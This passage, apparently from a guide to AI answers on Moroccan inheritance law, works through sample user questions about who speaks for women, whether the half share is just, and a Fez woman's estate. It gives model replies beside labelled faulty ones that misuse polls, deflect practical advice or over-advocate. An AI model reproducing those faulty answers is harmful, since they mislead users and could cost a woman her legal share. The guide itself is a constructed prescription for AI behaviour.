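A common faulty answer is "A recent survey found that 89% of urban women oppose equal inheritance, so Moroccan women reject feminism." The statistic is unchecked. It is from 2016 and covers urban men and women together. The conclusion would be wrong even with the correct number, because 78% of women in the 2024 poll wanted mothers to have the same legal guardianship of their children as fathers, which the associations also demand.

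### A journalist asks who speaks for Moroccan women

A foreign journalist planning an article asks, "Who speaks for Moroccan women on inheritance?" The AI should compare each claim to speak for them with the evidence:

> No single organisation represents Moroccan women on inheritance. About thirty feminist associations have asked for new inheritance rules. They know the problem well, but 62% of women in a 2024 poll opposed equal shares. On ta'sib they may be closer to most women, about 60% of whom rejected it in 2019–20. The Justice and Development Party says that equal shares go against Moroccans' convictions. Most women polled also oppose equal shares, but that doesn't make the party their representative. The Higher Council of Ulema gives opinions on religious law, not on what women want. You could interview a feminist association, a women's group that defends the present rules, and women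 who have inherited under them, including some in the countryside. You could also ask each group about its members and funding.

Counting associations is a poor substitute for this comparison. Hespress reports that the commission heard from about 1,300 associations, unions and academic bodies, among them women's associations and groups concerned with men's issues. That total shows how many groups were heard, not what they asked for, so it can't support a claim that 1,300 organisations backed reform or that only thirty of them wanted equal inheritance.

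The faulty answer here is "Moroccan women are demanding equal inheritance, but Islamists and clerics stand in their way." It attributes the associations' demand to every woman in the country, which is the first of the habits Wendy Salkin describes in listeners. It also leaves out the women who oppose equal shares, who outnumber the women who support equal shares by two to one. Quoting the party as the voice of Moroccan women would be the same mistake, because it would leave out the women who support equal shares.

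### A user asks whether the rule is just

Another user asks, "Is it just that a Moroccan daughter inherits half as much as her brother?" The polls can't answer this, so they should take up very little of the reply:

Defenders of the rule say that God laid it down in the Qur'an. Many add that it is fair because a man has to support his wife and children, while a woman may keep what she inherits for herself. Critics reply that a daughter is as much her parents' child as a son is, and that Morocco's constitution promises women and men equal rights. Some critics argue from Islam itself, saying that the verse assumed a society in which men provided for women. Part of this dispute is about facts. The argument from men's duties is weaker wherever brothers don't support their sisters, and women now head about one Moroccan household in six. It is weaker still for ta'sib if the uncle who takes part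 of a girl's inheritance does nothing for her afterwards. But evidence about whether men meet their duties won't change the minds of people who believe the rule is God's command, or of people who believe in equal treatment. Most Moroccans support the half share, but that doesn't make it just or unjust.

This reply doesn't give a verdict, which fits both companies' rules, but it shows the user which argument depends on evidence and what that evidence suggests. The figure for households headed by women, which Zouiten cites from the state statistics office, is limited evidence because a widow who heads a household may still get money from her brother. Critics of ta'sib say that a dead man's relatives typically don't support his wife and children. A survey of what heirs actually do for their sisters and nieces would be better evidence than the household figure or the critics' claim.

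One faulty answer would use a survey as evidence for a moral conclusion: "Justice depends on culture. Most Moroccans, including most women, accept the rule, so it is just in Morocco." Developers who worry about imposing Western values may find this attractive, but it treats Morocco as having one view. The same reasoning would imply that ta'sib is just, since 54% of adults accept it, even though most women don't. An answer that only called the rule a relic of patriarchy would also be faulty, because users couldn't judge the defenders' reasons without seeing them.

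### A Moroccan woman asks about her father's estate

A woman in Fez writes that her father died last month. Her mother and grandparents are dead, and her two brothers want her to sign a paper about the family house. She asks what she can do. Her question is a practical one, and the answer should begin with the paper:

> I'm sorry about your father. I'd wait to sign anything until someone independent of your brothers has explained it to you. If the three of you are the only heirs, the law gives you one-fifth of what is left after debts and any valid will, and each of your brothers two-fifths. They can't take your share without your consent. An *adoul*, a notary who handles family matters, can draw up the certificate that names the heirs, and the land registry can confirm who owns the house if it is registered. You are all free to agree on equal shares. If your brothers won't divide the house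 or buy you out, you can ask a court to order a division or a sale. The planned reform of the Family Code hasn't changed any of this. A lawyer or a women's legal advice centre can check the details with you. Are you under pressure to sign, or worried about how your brothers will react if you refuse?

The answer would change with the facts. If her father were alive and wanted to treat his children equally, the AI should explain how he could use gifts to do so, and warn that a will can't normally favour one heir unless the others consent. It should also warn her about a sham sale, because Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung cites a scholar who calls such solutions precarious and dependent on correct procedure. If she had no brothers, the AI would need to ask about her father's siblings and other relatives, who might be entitled to part of the house. Her own view of the half share doesn't matter unless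 she brings it up, since she may think the rule fair and still want the fifth it gives her.

The faulty version is "Inheritance is a sensitive subject in Morocco, and most women accept the traditional rules. You may want to talk to your brothers and preserve family harmony." It answers a request for advice with public opinion. It could also leave her with less than the law gives her, since her brothers may be asking her to sign away the fifth she is owed even under the traditional rules. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung reports that in some parts of Morocco custom keeps women from inheriting even what the Family Code gives them.

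An eager supporter of reform could also fail her by urging her to demand an equal share in court under the constitution. Judges apply the Family Code, so she would probably lose, after paying a lawyer and quarrelling with her brothers. She may still choose to sue, but the AI should tell her this first.
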